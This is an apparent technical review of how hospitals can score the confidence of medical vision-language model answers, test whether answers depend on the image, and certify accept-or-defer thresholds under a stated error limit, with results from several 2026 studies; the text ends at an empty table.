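Without the grouping step, a program would treat each wording as a separate answer. Agreement would drop to 0.3 and entropy would rise to 1.70, mostly because of synonyms. Grouping also requires someone to decide what counts as a synonym. "Consolidation" on a chest film often means pneumonia, but bleeding can cause it too.

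Embedding methods avoid explicit groups. A separate program, the encoder, turns each answer into a list of numbers x_i, so that answers with similar meanings should lie close together. The score is their average squared distance from the mean answer x̄:

spread = (1/N) × Σ ‖x_i − x̄‖²

How well this score ranks answers depends heavily on the encoder. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni et al., 2026), the score ranked most models' answers no better than chance when it used a general-purpose encoder. Switching to an encoder trained on biomedical text raised the score's AUROC for the largest Qwen model from 0.47 to 0.60.

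All of these methods fail when a model repeats the same mistake. Ten identical wrong answers give perfect agreement, zero entropy and almost no spread. Byun's team asked eight open models each question 20 times and found that average agreement exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B had 95% agreement and 65% accuracy, so a large share of its answers must have agreement scores tied at or near 100%. Stated confidence had the same problem on brain MRI.

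### Probes trained on internal states

A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's internal activations, h, while the VLM answers and estimates the probability that the answer is right:

c = g(h)

Training g requires access to the model's weights and a set of answers marked right or wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues first trained four kinds of probe on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. On the CT, MRI and X-ray questions, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, compared with 0.66 for token likelihood, which needs no training. On pathology questions, all four probes did worse than token likelihood.

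Training on local medical questions helped much more. With 1,000 labelled questions, half for training and half for setting a threshold, the best probe's AUROC on the CT, MRI and X-ray set rose from 0.695 to 0.835. On pathology, with 2,500 questions, it rose from 0.589 to 0.831.

Those gains are less impressive when compared with the team's control, a simple classifier that received the question's text and category but not the image or the answer. It reached AUROCs of 0.786 and 0.782 on the same two sets, so much of what the probe had learned was which kinds of question the model tends to get right. That is useful to a hospital that asks a VLM many different questions, but not to one that asks "Is there a pleural effusion?" of every film, because the question never changes. The probe still added about 0.05 to the text classifier's AUROC on both sets, and it let far more answers through under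 a guaranteed error limit.

### Eight methods on twelve models

Fazla and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons in June 2026, with eight scoring methods and 12 VLMs. They used 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight image types: CT, MRI, X-ray, endoscopy, tissue slides (histopathology), other microscopy, retinal photographs and close-up photographs of skin. Eleven of the models were open, including two trained for medicine, and the twelfth was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini. Each model answered every question ten times for each of up to four orderings of the options, and the most common answer counted as the model's answer.

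The eight methods were the three token scores described above, sample agreement, semantic entropy, two measures of embedded spread, and a hybrid. The hybrid takes the probability of each whole sampled answer, rescales these probabilities to add up to one, and computes their entropy, so it needs both repeated runs and token probabilities.

To measure calibration, the team used expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

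ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

In the ten-film example, Score B gives every answer a confidence between 90% and 99%. With ten equal bins, all the answers fall in the same bin, so the ECE is the mean confidence minus the accuracy, or 0.945 − 0.70 = 0.245, compared with zero for Score A.

The models got between 33.9% and 47.0% of the questions right. Across all combinations of model and method, AUROC ran from 0.48 to 0.72 and ECE from 0.11 to 0.59. The table shows six of the models.

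| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, probability of chosen option | AUROC, sample agreement | ECE, best to worst method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 0.720 | 0.657 | 0.20–0.31 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 0.642 | 0.571 | 0.39–0.43 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 0.551 | 0.561 | 0.19–0.53 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | 0.670 | 0.628 | 0.19–0.49 |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 0.578 | 0.508 | 0.44–0.59 |
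| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 0.491 | 0.549 | 0.15–0.45 |

The probability of the chosen option was among the best scores for ranking on 11 of the 12 models, even though it needs only one run. It was also among the worst calibrated on some models, including both MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine. The calibration figures partly reflect how the team converted the scores. Several methods produce numbers with no upper limit, so the team rescaled them to 0–1 without checking them against correct answers. Rescaling doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

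The choice of method mattered less than the model's accuracy on the type of image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 69.3% of MRI questions right, and its confidence scores were most useful there. On endoscopy and tissue slides it got only 34.2% and 32.3% right. No method had an AUROC above about 0.6 on those images, and ECE was around 0.40. GPT-4.1-Mini's confidence scores were also best on MRI and worst on endoscopy. In 74 of the 96 combinations of model and method, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across image types was at least 0.5. But each correlation is based on only eight points, and for the Molmo and MedGemma models the pattern was weak or reversed.

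One likely explanation is guessing. The questions had two to five options, so a model that can't interpret an image will still pick the right answer fairly often, and its probabilities and repeated answers don't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. This is a problem for hospitals because a threshold works worst on the images where they most need one. If a VLM gets a third of endoscopy questions right, handing off every endoscopy image is safer than relying on a score to find the correct answers.

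### When the right answer is not on the list

Multiple-choice tests always include a correct option, but a patient's disease may be missing from a hospital's list. Fazla's team tested models with the option "None of the options is correct." Accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points when they added this option and kept the right answer, but by 12.3 to 32.7 points when it replaced the right answer and so became correct. In the second test, Molmo-7B dropped from 33.9% to under 2%.

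A usable score should have shown much more uncertainty in the second test. For GPT-4.1-Mini, accuracy fell by 12.3 points while uncertainty, measured by the probability of the chosen option, rose by only 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. For Molmo-7B, uncertainty on the same measure fell by 28 points, so the model became more confident as nearly all its answers became wrong. Sample agreement on Qwen2.5-VL-72B performed best, with uncertainty rising by 11.3 points as accuracy fell by 15.6. Part of the problem may be that the probabilities of the options add up to roughly one. If a model rarely picks "none", removing the right answer mostly shifts that answer's probability to the wrong ones.

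The scores on the original questions helped predict which correct answers would turn wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the probability of the chosen option predicted this with an AUROC of 0.80 when "none" was added to the options, but only 0.65 when it replaced the right answer. The figures for GPT-4.1-Mini were 0.77 and 0.63. A hospital could therefore use a score threshold to hand off some fragile answers in advance. The threshold would not show that a particular patient's diagnosis is missing from the list, so the hospital would still have to check the list.

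### Recalibration

A hospital with labelled cases can correct a score that is too high or too low. Temperature scaling, the simplest method for a model that gives each option a probability, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one:

new p_k = p_k^(1/T) ÷ Σ p_j^(1/T)

A T above 1 pulls the probabilities together and makes the model less confident, and a T below 1 does the opposite. With two options at 90% and 10%, for example, a T of 2 gives 75% and 25%. The hospital picks the T that best fits its labelled cases. *HybridDualPathNet* (2026) reports that a T of 0.60 cut ECE from 0.130 to 0.015 for an underconfident image classifier that sorts brain MRI into Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and neither.

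Platt scaling does a similar job for a single confidence score by fitting an S-shaped curve from the score to the share of answers that were right. In tests by Byun and colleagues, it cut the average ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042 for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the best prompt change only reduced it to 0.356.

But Platt scaling did not change the AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order. For any recalibration g that preserves the order, c ≥ τ exactly when g(c) ≥ g(τ), so each threshold on the new scores accepts the same answers as some threshold on the old ones. Relabelling therefore could not raise the coverage of score A in the ten-film example.

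Recalibration doesn't help identify wrong answers, but it is still worthwhile for any number a clinician will see and for a cost rule, whose thresholds are probabilities.

Temperature scaling can slightly change how cases rank by confidence when there are three or more options. Suppose a model gives one film 73% pneumonia and 27% atelectasis, and another 79% pneumonia with 10.5% each for atelectasis and a mass. With a T of 2, the top probabilities become 62% and 58%, so the first film now ranks higher. Such swaps don't necessarily improve the ranking.

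### Changing the order

Recalibrating scores separately for each type of image can improve the ranking of answers. Suppose that answers scored at 80% are right 70% of the time on MRI and 30% of the time on tissue slides. A single curve fitted to equal numbers of both would rescore them all at 50%. Two curves would give 70% and 30%, which ranks the MRI answers above the tissue-slide answers. Any method that improves the ranking has to use information that the original score left out, in this case the type of image.

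Byun's team altered the image and compared the outputs to estimate whether the answer depends on the image. Adding this signal raised AUROC by 5.3 percentage points on average over eight models, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open-ended questions. It helped less on yes-or-no questions, where it slightly worsened the ranking by stated confidence for one model.

Tang and Chen took a different route with OmniMed-Jev, their model from the autumn of 2026 that gives a probability for each listed answer. Its input has a marker after each candidate answer. A small scoring layer reads the network's internal state at each marker and converts it into a score z_k, and the scores become probabilities:

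p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ Σ exp(z_j)

Training adjusts these probabilities directly to match the correct answers. To compare OmniMed-Jev with the text-writing version of the same 4-billion-parameter model, the team calculated the text-writing version's probability for each candidate from its token probabilities. The table lists the text-writing version first and OmniMed-Jev second. Average selective risk is selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage.

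| Task | Accuracy of the top-scored candidate | ECE | Average selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a class (200 images) | 55.0% / 64.0% | 0.26 / 0.08 | 0.202 / 0.135 |
| Findings on chest X-rays (2,795 yes-or-no decisions) | 51.7% / 93.5% | 0.30 / 0.01 | 0.247 / 0.013 |
| Heart function and retinal grade (200 images) | 46.5% / 48.0% | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.227 / 0.228 |

OmniMed-Jev is clearly better calibrated, although Tang and Chen didn't compare it with a text-writing model after Platt scaling, which might have closed much of the gap. The evidence that its scores rank answers better is weaker, because selective risk falls whenever a model makes fewer errors, even if its scores are no better at identifying them, and accuracy also rose in the first two rows.

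Even that rise in accuracy seems to come largely from how the team reconstructed the probabilities. When the text-writing version wrote its answer directly, it named the right class for 127 of the 200 images, compared with 128 for OmniMed-Jev. On chest X-rays, the findings it listed were also about as accurate as OmniMed-Jev's. It did badly only when the team asked about each finding separately, which it had not been trained to do. In the third row, where accuracy was about equal, selective risk didn't improve. The team also tested cell counting, but the reconstructed probabilities were never highest for the right count, so that comparison provides little evidence about ranking.

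OmniMed-Jev also handled "none" poorly. With "none" added as a candidate, the model gave it an average probability of 40% on decisions the model got right and 17% on those it got wrong. A rule that handed off cases with a high probability of "none" would therefore send clinicians mostly cases the model had got right.

Dhinagar and colleagues built CALM-VLM, a VLM that takes a 3D MRI of the whole brain. They trained it to detect Alzheimer's disease and stroke, applied temperature scaling and let it abstain when its confidence was low. On scans from ten countries, its AUROC was 0.951 for detecting Alzheimer's and 0.905 for stroke. Adjusted for coverage, the gain over the uncalibrated model was 5% to 13%. Temperature scaling can't reorder cases when there are only two possible answers, so the improvement in AUROC must come from leaving out uncertain scans. This suggests the original ranking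 was already useful.

### Which score to use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models that are small by late-2026 standards. The one proprietary model, GPT-4.1-Mini, is a small model from 2025. None of these studies includes a current leading model such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. If scores rank answers better where a model is more accurate, stronger models should have more useful scores. In Fazla's comparison, the largest Qwen model had a higher best AUROC than the smaller ones, which fits that pattern. Calibration is less likely to improve by itself. In Byun's tests, larger models were about as overconfident as smaller ones. In *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), the most accurate of six VLMs on brain MRI was also the most overconfident when wrong.

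If the vendor provides token probabilities and the question has a fixed set of answers, the probability of the chosen answer is the best starting point. It needs only one run, and more elaborate methods rarely beat it. *Predictive Entropy Links Calibration and Paraphrase Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan, 2026) reports that another simple score, the entropy from a single run, detected errors on chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.657 for an ensemble of five fine-tuned versions of the model. A hospital that also has the model's weights and at least 1,000 labelled questions can try a probe, but should compare it with a classifier that is given only the question.

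If the vendor returns only text, the choice is mainly between stated confidence and repeated sampling, and the better one depends on the model. On open-ended questions, InternVL3-8B had an AUROC of 0.764 with 20 samples and 0.614 with stated confidence, while Qwen3-VL-8B had 0.643 with sampling and 0.710 with stated confidence. A hospital should therefore test both on its own labelled cases before paying for 20 runs per question. It also shouldn't adopt stated confidence untested just because it is cheap, since that method did poorly on brain MRI.

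Getting a confidence score for a drafted report is harder, because these comparisons score short answers. A hospital could ask the model a yes-or-no question about each finding in its draft and use the probability of "yes". But Tang and Chen's text-writing model got barely half of the separate yes-or-no questions right, even though it listed findings about as well as OmniMed-Jev. The score from a follow-up question may therefore be a poor guide to whether the sentence in the report is correct, so the hospital would have to test it against errors in the drafts.

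## Checking whether the image supports an answer

The wording of a question is sometimes enough to produce a high confidence score, whatever the image shows. Suppose a transfer error attaches a blank file to the record of the 70-year-old woman with a fever and a cough. A VLM asked "Has the left pleural effusion grown?" may still answer "Yes, slightly", because the question implies that there is an effusion. The same can happen if the film is too blurred to read, shows her knee or belongs to another patient.

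In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven small VLMs and three sets of yes-or-no questions about medical images. They kept each question the same but removed the image, blacked it out or swapped it for another from the same set.

| Image shown | Accuracy | Average confidence | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76.2% | 87.1% | – |
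| None | 54.4% | 79.0% | 60.4% |
| Black | 54.0% | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Another medical image | 56.0% | 90.1% | 61.9% |

Two unrelated yes-or-no answers match about half the time, so the figures in the last column are only modestly above chance. More worryingly, average confidence was higher with the wrong image than with the right one, even though accuracy fell nearly to chance, so a threshold on confidence would accept many of these answers. Uncertainty also rose too little when Fazla and colleagues removed the correct option from their questions.

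### Questions with a false premise

Sometimes the image is fine but the question assumes something the image contradicts. *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a question about what could explain the heart's abnormal outline on a CT scan that doesn't include the heart. The right reply is that the scan doesn't show the heart.

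*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test of such failures built from 300 cases, with four radiologists supervising. Two radiologists annotated every case and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The fourth, from another medical center, had no part in building the test and answered the questions to provide a human comparison. The radiologists reworded each question, negated it, dropped a detail, made it answerable without the image or added a false premise. Software altered the images by graying out the region that held the answer, graying out everything else, or swapping left and right. Each of the 2,556 resulting questions had five options, including a safe reply such as correcting the premise or calling the image inadequate.

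The silent-failure rate is the share of false-premise questions on which the model chose anything other than the safe reply.

| | Accuracy on the original questions | Silent-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.3% | 62.8% |

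GPT-5.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4 on the original questions but accepted more false premises, so a hospital can't infer how often a model accepts false premises from its accuracy. Failures were also common on the traps that the radiologists put in the highest risk tier, with failure rates of 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 68.9% for GPT-4o.

These rates may underestimate those in ordinary use, where nobody lists the safe reply as an option. On the other hand, the models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, and their developers have since released stronger models. The human figure comes from one radiologist.

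When the relevant region of the image was grayed out, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often failed to give the safe reply, which was the correct answer. Its accuracy was 49.5 percentage points higher when it saw only that region, so it evidently used that part of the image. The radiologist's accuracy differed by only 4.5 points between the two conditions.

### When the lesion is hidden or erased

In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 skin photographs and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. It abstained in only 12% of cases, and when it did answer, it defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When prompted to describe the lesion's location, type, shape, color and texture before deciding, it abstained in 72%.

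The longer prompt is easy to adopt, and it also raised accuracy on unmasked photographs, from 16.7% to 24.8% on one set with 20 conditions. But the model still diagnosed the hidden lesion in 28% of the masked images. The team doesn't report how often the new prompt led to abstention when the lesion was visible, which a hospital would need to know to estimate the extra handoffs.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, used software to replace 219 lesions with plausible surrounding tissue, which is harder to notice than a black patch. As a control, Gurram edited an area of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact. A model that reacted only to signs of editing would treat both versions alike. Nine leading models, tested at the end of October, still reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased lesions. The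 table shows four of them, along with MedScope-4B, a small model that Gurram trained on edited images.

| Model | Correct when the lesion was present | Erased lesions still reported | Healthy images with a reported finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |
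| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% |

Some of those reports may have been reasonable. Two trainee physicians, who didn't know which images Gurram had edited, still saw the finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. A tumor can push nearby tissue aside, for instance, and erasing only the tumor would leave that sign. Colonoscopy was the only type of imaging in which the physicians reported findings about as rarely on erased images as on healthy ones, and they each read just six erased colonoscopy images. The models' result for colonoscopy is still the most convincing. Together, the nine models reported 96% of real polyps and 45% of erased ones.

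Gurram then looked for where a model loses the evidence. This requires access to the model's internal states, so Gurram used Qwen3.5-4B, the open model from which MedScope-4B was built. A simple probe on those states flagged erased lesions 55 to 57 percentage points more often than intact lesions with an edit around them. The model's answers differed by only 2 points between the two groups. The internal states therefore carried much of the information about whether a lesion had been erased, but the answers barely reflected it. After the model was trained on edited images, its answers separated the two groups about as well as a probe could. The remaining errors seem to come from perception, since the trained model also missed 15% to 20% of real lesions in unedited images.

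The dermatology results support the same conclusion. MedGemma's image encoder, the part that turns pixels into numbers, was on average 10 points more accurate than the whole model at matching photographs to disease names. Neither result shows where the largest commercial models lose the evidence in an image.

Gurram also proved a limit on what an abstention rule can do. Let S be all the signals available to the rule, such as the model's answer and its confidence. Then:

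P(withhold "present" | lesion erased) − P(withhold "present" | lesion intact) ≤ TV

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any set of values of S. Suppose the only signal is a confidence score, and the best cut-off flags 30% of images with erased lesions and 20% of those with intact ones. If no other set of scores separates the groups better, no rule based on that score can make the two rates differ by more than 10 percentage points. A stricter threshold would send more images from both groups to a clinician. Gurram screened 270 decision rules, and none passed the tests set in advance.

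Training can overcome this limit because it changes the signals, but the trained model may miss conditions that were rare in its training data. MedScope-4B missed all 48 collapsed lungs in a later test, probably because its first round of training included only four images of a collapsed lung. A version retrained with more examples found 53 of 100 in new patients.

### Letting the model decline

The prompts in the dermatology test listed diagnoses but no option to decline, so the obvious first step is to add one. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of doing so with MedAbstain, a set of text-only medical exam questions. Each question came in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key facts removed, and one with both changes. The team measured a model's uncertainty by how many answer options it had to keep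 to include the right one 90% of the time.

For most models, the added option raised uncertainty much more than the missing facts did. Part of that rise may occur simply because an extra option can make the list longer. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference to abstention.

Models given the option to abstain didn't necessarily use it well. On questions with facts removed, human annotators thought abstention was appropriate in 77.6% of the cases they labeled. The model abstained in only 13.2% of those, and 71.4% of its abstentions were appropriate. Abstaining at random would have been appropriate 77.6% of the time, so there is no sign that the model picked the right cases, although Machcha and colleagues take the 71.4% to mean that it rarely abstained without need. The percentages are consistent with a sample of just 49 questions and seven abstentions,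 which would be too few to show whether the model chose well.

An option to abstain also covers two situations that need different responses. If the film is blurred, someone should retake it. If it is clear but the model can't tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung, a retake won't help and the case should go to a clinician. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, separates these cases by having the model answer, request clarification if the input is corrupted, or abstain if it is genuinely uncertain. The study tested four medical VLMs on chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs, with corrupted images, corrupted text and mismatched image-text pairs. Performance fell sharply, and entropy-based uncertainty scores were only weakly related to whether answers were right.

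The study's remedy is a reliability layer, a small probe that needs fewer than 500 labeled examples. It improved AUROC by up to 6 to 8 points over entropy scores, including semantic entropy. That is useful for a probe that needs so little labeled data, but the figure is a best case and the entropy scores were weak to begin with.

Letting the model decide when to ask for more information seems less promising. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (October 2026), Yang and Wu showed three language models 50 synthetic patient histories four times each, with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the facts revealed. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician, and they disagreed on which to do in 137 of the 200 cases. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had all the facts, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

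Yang and Wu also compared giving Qwen the fact it requested with giving it one drawn at random. Qwen then gave a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases with the requested fact and 57.1% with the random one, a difference that could be due to chance. Its diagnoses were correct about equally often, at 64.8% and 66.7%. So asking may have made the model more likely to answer without making its answers more reliable.

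The option to ask also didn't clearly improve on a plain choice between diagnosing and abstaining. It turned 14 of Qwen's 32 wrong diagnoses into correct ones or deferrals, but it also lost 43 of Qwen's 105 correct diagnoses. The patients were invented and described in text, so the figures won't carry over directly to VLMs.

### Five checks before the threshold

A hospital can avoid much of this by checking the inputs itself, starting with the check that takes the least work. It should set its confidence threshold using only cases that pass these checks, because the threshold will apply only to them. Each check will also wrongly stop some good cases. If each stopped 3% of them, independently of the others, five checks would stop about 14% (1 − 0.97⁵), and the hospital would have to subtract those from its coverage.

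The first check is whether the image type and body part match the request. Scanners normally record both in the image file, so software can easily make this comparison. Phone photographs lack this information, and files can be mislabeled, so a model may need to check the image too. In *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), four VLMs agreed on the image type for 89.2% of 2,043 exam images, and a clinician reviewed every label. At that rate, a hospital that had a person review only the disagreements would send them about one image in nine. VLMs are also fairly good at recognizing anatomy. One small model answered 93.3% of multiple-choice anatomy questions correctly in *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), although models did far worse at identifying diseases. Asking a VLM specific questions is safer than asking whether anything looks wrong. The 17 VLMs in *MedObvious* (2026) were unreliable at spotting the odd image in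 a set, and several reported problems in normal sets. Even if they worked perfectly, checks of image type and body part would not detect that a chest film was blurred or came from another patient.

The next check is image quality. Simple pixel statistics can catch blank files and pure noise, as in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), where a blank image stood out because its pixel values didn't vary at all. Blur is harder to check because the acceptable amount depends on the model. Jiang and colleagues blurred their images in steps until the images added less than a fifth as much to accuracy as the originals had. Qwen3.5-397B reached that point at a blur setting of 16 pixels and GPT-4o at 64. The main drawback of rejecting an image is having to repeat it, which takes time and, for an X-ray, exposes the patient to a little more radiation. Some patients are too ill to pose for a better film, so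 their cases should go straight to a clinician. A quality check can also pass a sharp film in which a tube hides the lesion.

The third check is whether the image matches the patient and the question. Comparing the patient's identifiers in the file with those in the request takes little work, and it's the only one of the five checks designed to catch another patient's chest film. A separate program can check the image against the question by scoring how similar they are. In one example from *Detect Before You Leap*, LLaVA-NeXT-110B received an unrelated picture and a question about how the patient was positioned for the scan. It answered that the patient was lying on their back and classed the picture as related. The similarity score was 0.08, compared with 0.38 for a matching image and question in another example, and the system withheld the answer. Older VLMs were poor at noticing mismatches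 themselves. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3.5 caught 35.0% and GPT-4o caught 8.8%. To test newer models, a hospital could use the 1,000 questions in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026), which include mismatched images, false premises and misleading suggestions.

Similarity scores won't detect most false premises, because a question about a nodule's size fits any chest film, whether or not it shows a nodule. The hospital can have the model answer "Is there a nodule?" first, which requires one more run. Gurram's results suggest that the model will sometimes answer yes when there is no nodule.

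Blanking the image tests whether the answer depends on it. Suppose a VLM answers "yes" with 95% probability to a question about each of two films. When a black image replaces each film, the probability of "yes" falls to 60% for the first and 93% for the second. The answer is still "yes" both times, so checking only whether the answer changed would miss the difference. The change in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), is −2.5 for the first film and −0.4 for the second, whose answer hardly depended on the image.

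Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Checking whether the answer changed detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.538, close to chance, while a score built from these shifts reached 0.711. Adding their other signals raised it to 0.736, compared with 0.616 for asking the model whether its answer was true. With an error limit of 5%, the combined score allowed 31.9% of answers to be accepted, compared with 20.5% for the true-or-false question. Their results table doesn't show how well the probability of the chosen answer detects errors on its own. That probability also affects the size of the shift, so it may account for some of the gain.

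This is the most demanding of the automatic checks. Wu and colleagues ran each question four extra times, once with no image and once each with a black, noisy and blurred image, and they needed token probabilities and labeled answers to fit the score. The check also misses errors about small details, because an answer can depend on the image as a whole without depending on a lesion in it. Gurram tried training a model to change its answer when the whole image was swapped. The model could already tell the images apart easily, and the training didn't make it significantly better at noticing an erased lesion.

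The check for missing clinical facts comes last because finding them takes staff time. The language models were poor at choosing when to ask, so a fixed list of required facts for each type of question is safer than relying on the VLM to request what it needs. For example, "Has the effusion grown?" requires an earlier film, and a question about the likely cause of a hazy patch requires the patient's symptoms. If a listed item is missing, the system can request it once and pass the case to a clinician if it doesn't arrive within a time limit. The list won't include facts that matter only for unusual patients, such as a recent trip or a rare drug.

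## Setting a threshold with a stated error limit

After a hospital has a score for each answer and checks on the input, it still has to choose the score above which it accepts the model's answers. If it chose the lowest threshold that met its error limit on past cases, errors on new patients would often exceed that limit, because the threshold may have met it partly by chance. A certified threshold includes a margin for chance, which requires either more labelled cases or letting the model answer fewer cases.

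### From an error budget to a threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, set out a procedure that works with any model and any score and requires no retraining. For a VLM that answers questions, it has five steps:

1. The hospital fixes its error budget α, such as 5%, and the chance δ that it will accept of certifying a threshold that breaks the budget, often also 5%.
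2. Clinicians label a calibration set of local cases, marking each of the model's answers right or wrong.
3. The hospital lists candidate thresholds without looking at those labels.
4. For each candidate, it counts the accepted answers, k, and the wrong ones among them, e. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate.
5. It keeps the most permissive candidate whose bound is within the budget. If none passes, every case goes to a clinician.

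The exact binomial bound in step 4 is the error rate p at which k answers would contain e or fewer errors with a probability of only δ′:

Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(k − i) = δ′, summed over i = 0 to e

C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of k, and δ′ is δ divided by the number of candidates.

Suppose a hospital has 600 labelled films and the model's answer to "Is there a pleural effusion?" for each one. With five candidate thresholds and a δ of 5%, δ′ is 1%. The counts are invented.

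| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 0 | 0% | 4.5% | Yes |
| 90% | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 4.1% | Yes |
| 80% | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 4.8% | Yes |
| 70% | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 6.3% | No |
| 60% | 500 | 30 | 6.0% | 8.9% | No |

The hospital would set the threshold at 80% and accept half of the films. Based on the observed error rate alone, it would have chosen 70% and accepted two-thirds. The true error rate at 70% may well be below 5%, but 400 accepted films are too few to rule out a rate of 6%.

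The 5% in δ means that if many hospitals ran this procedure on their own calibration sets, at most about 5% of them would get a threshold whose true selective risk was over budget. It is unrelated to the model's confidence in its answers.

Dividing δ by the number of candidates is called the Bonferroni correction. Without it, every bad threshold would have up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a hospital tested 100 bad thresholds, each on a separate set of cases, the chance of at least one passing could be as high as 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Tests on the same cases overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. The correction keeps it at 5% or less however much the tests overlap, but it makes each test stricter as the number of candidates grows. If the hospital had listed 100 candidates instead of five, none of the thresholds in the table would have passed.

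Another method, fixed-sequence testing, starts with a strict threshold, moves to more permissive ones and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5% for δ, because a bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its single test. In the example, this method also ends at 80%, since the bound at 70% is still 5.4%. The hospital has to choose the order without looking at the labels, and it can't start too high. A threshold that accepts only 40 films will fail a 5% limit even if all 40 answers are right, which would end the sequence at once. One early error can also end it. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points, with δ split between them.

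### How many cases to label

If the model makes no errors on the accepted cases, the binomial formula reduces to (1 − α)ᵏ ≤ δ′, so the smallest sufficient k is:

k = ln δ′ ÷ ln(1 − α), rounded up

The table gives this minimum for a δ of 5%.

| Error limit | Accepted cases, one threshold | Accepted cases, 100 thresholds | Labelled cases, 100 thresholds and 25% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 35 | 140 |
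| 10% | 29 | 73 | about 300 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 | about 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 | about 3,000 |

Only accepted cases count toward the minimum, so a model that is rarely confident needs a larger calibration set. The set should also contain only cases that pass the input checks. If the checks stop 14% of films, as in the earlier example, the hospital needs about 700 films to have 600 left.

A hospital should plan for more than the minimum number of accepted cases, because even a good model makes some errors. With 100 thresholds and a 5% limit, the requirement is 149 accepted cases if there are no errors, 196 if there is one, and 236 if there are two. A threshold with a true error rate of 2% is well below the limit, but it has only about a 5% chance of producing no errors in 149 cases.

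A hospital can limit missed disease as well as selective risk. Missed disease is the share of sick patients whose accepted answer is "normal". In Kim's check-up example, where 95 of 100 films are normal, a program that called every film normal could get a certificate at a 10% limit on selective risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that a threshold that passes a separate test for each limit needs no further correction for the number of limits. The test for missed disease counts only sick patients, so a 5% limit would require at least 149 of them with no misses, or about 3,000 check-up films.

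### What labelled cases have certified for VLMs

Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran this procedure on the nine confidence scores and five open VLMs in their comparison. The questions came from SLAKE (CT, MRI and X-ray images), PATH-VQA (pathology) and GMAI-MMBench (multiple-choice questions from many specialties). They tested 100 thresholds with a δ of 5%. For single models, their bound was slightly stricter than the exact binomial one, so a 5% error limit would require at least 168 accepted answers instead of 149.

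They first set one threshold for all five models' answers together, using scores that had not been trained on any medical questions. At a 20% error limit, the best certificate covered 11.5% of SLAKE answers and 7.1% of GMAI-MMBench answers, and no score produced a certificate for PATH-VQA. At a 10% limit, none of the nine scores produced a pooled certificate on any of the three sets.

Those pooled figures are a poor guide for a hospital that uses one model, because a shared threshold has to work for weak models as well as strong ones. The table gives certified coverage on SLAKE for each model separately. The two middle columns use the best of four scores that required no medical training, and the last uses a probe the team trained on medical questions.

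| Model | Accuracy | 20% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit, retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
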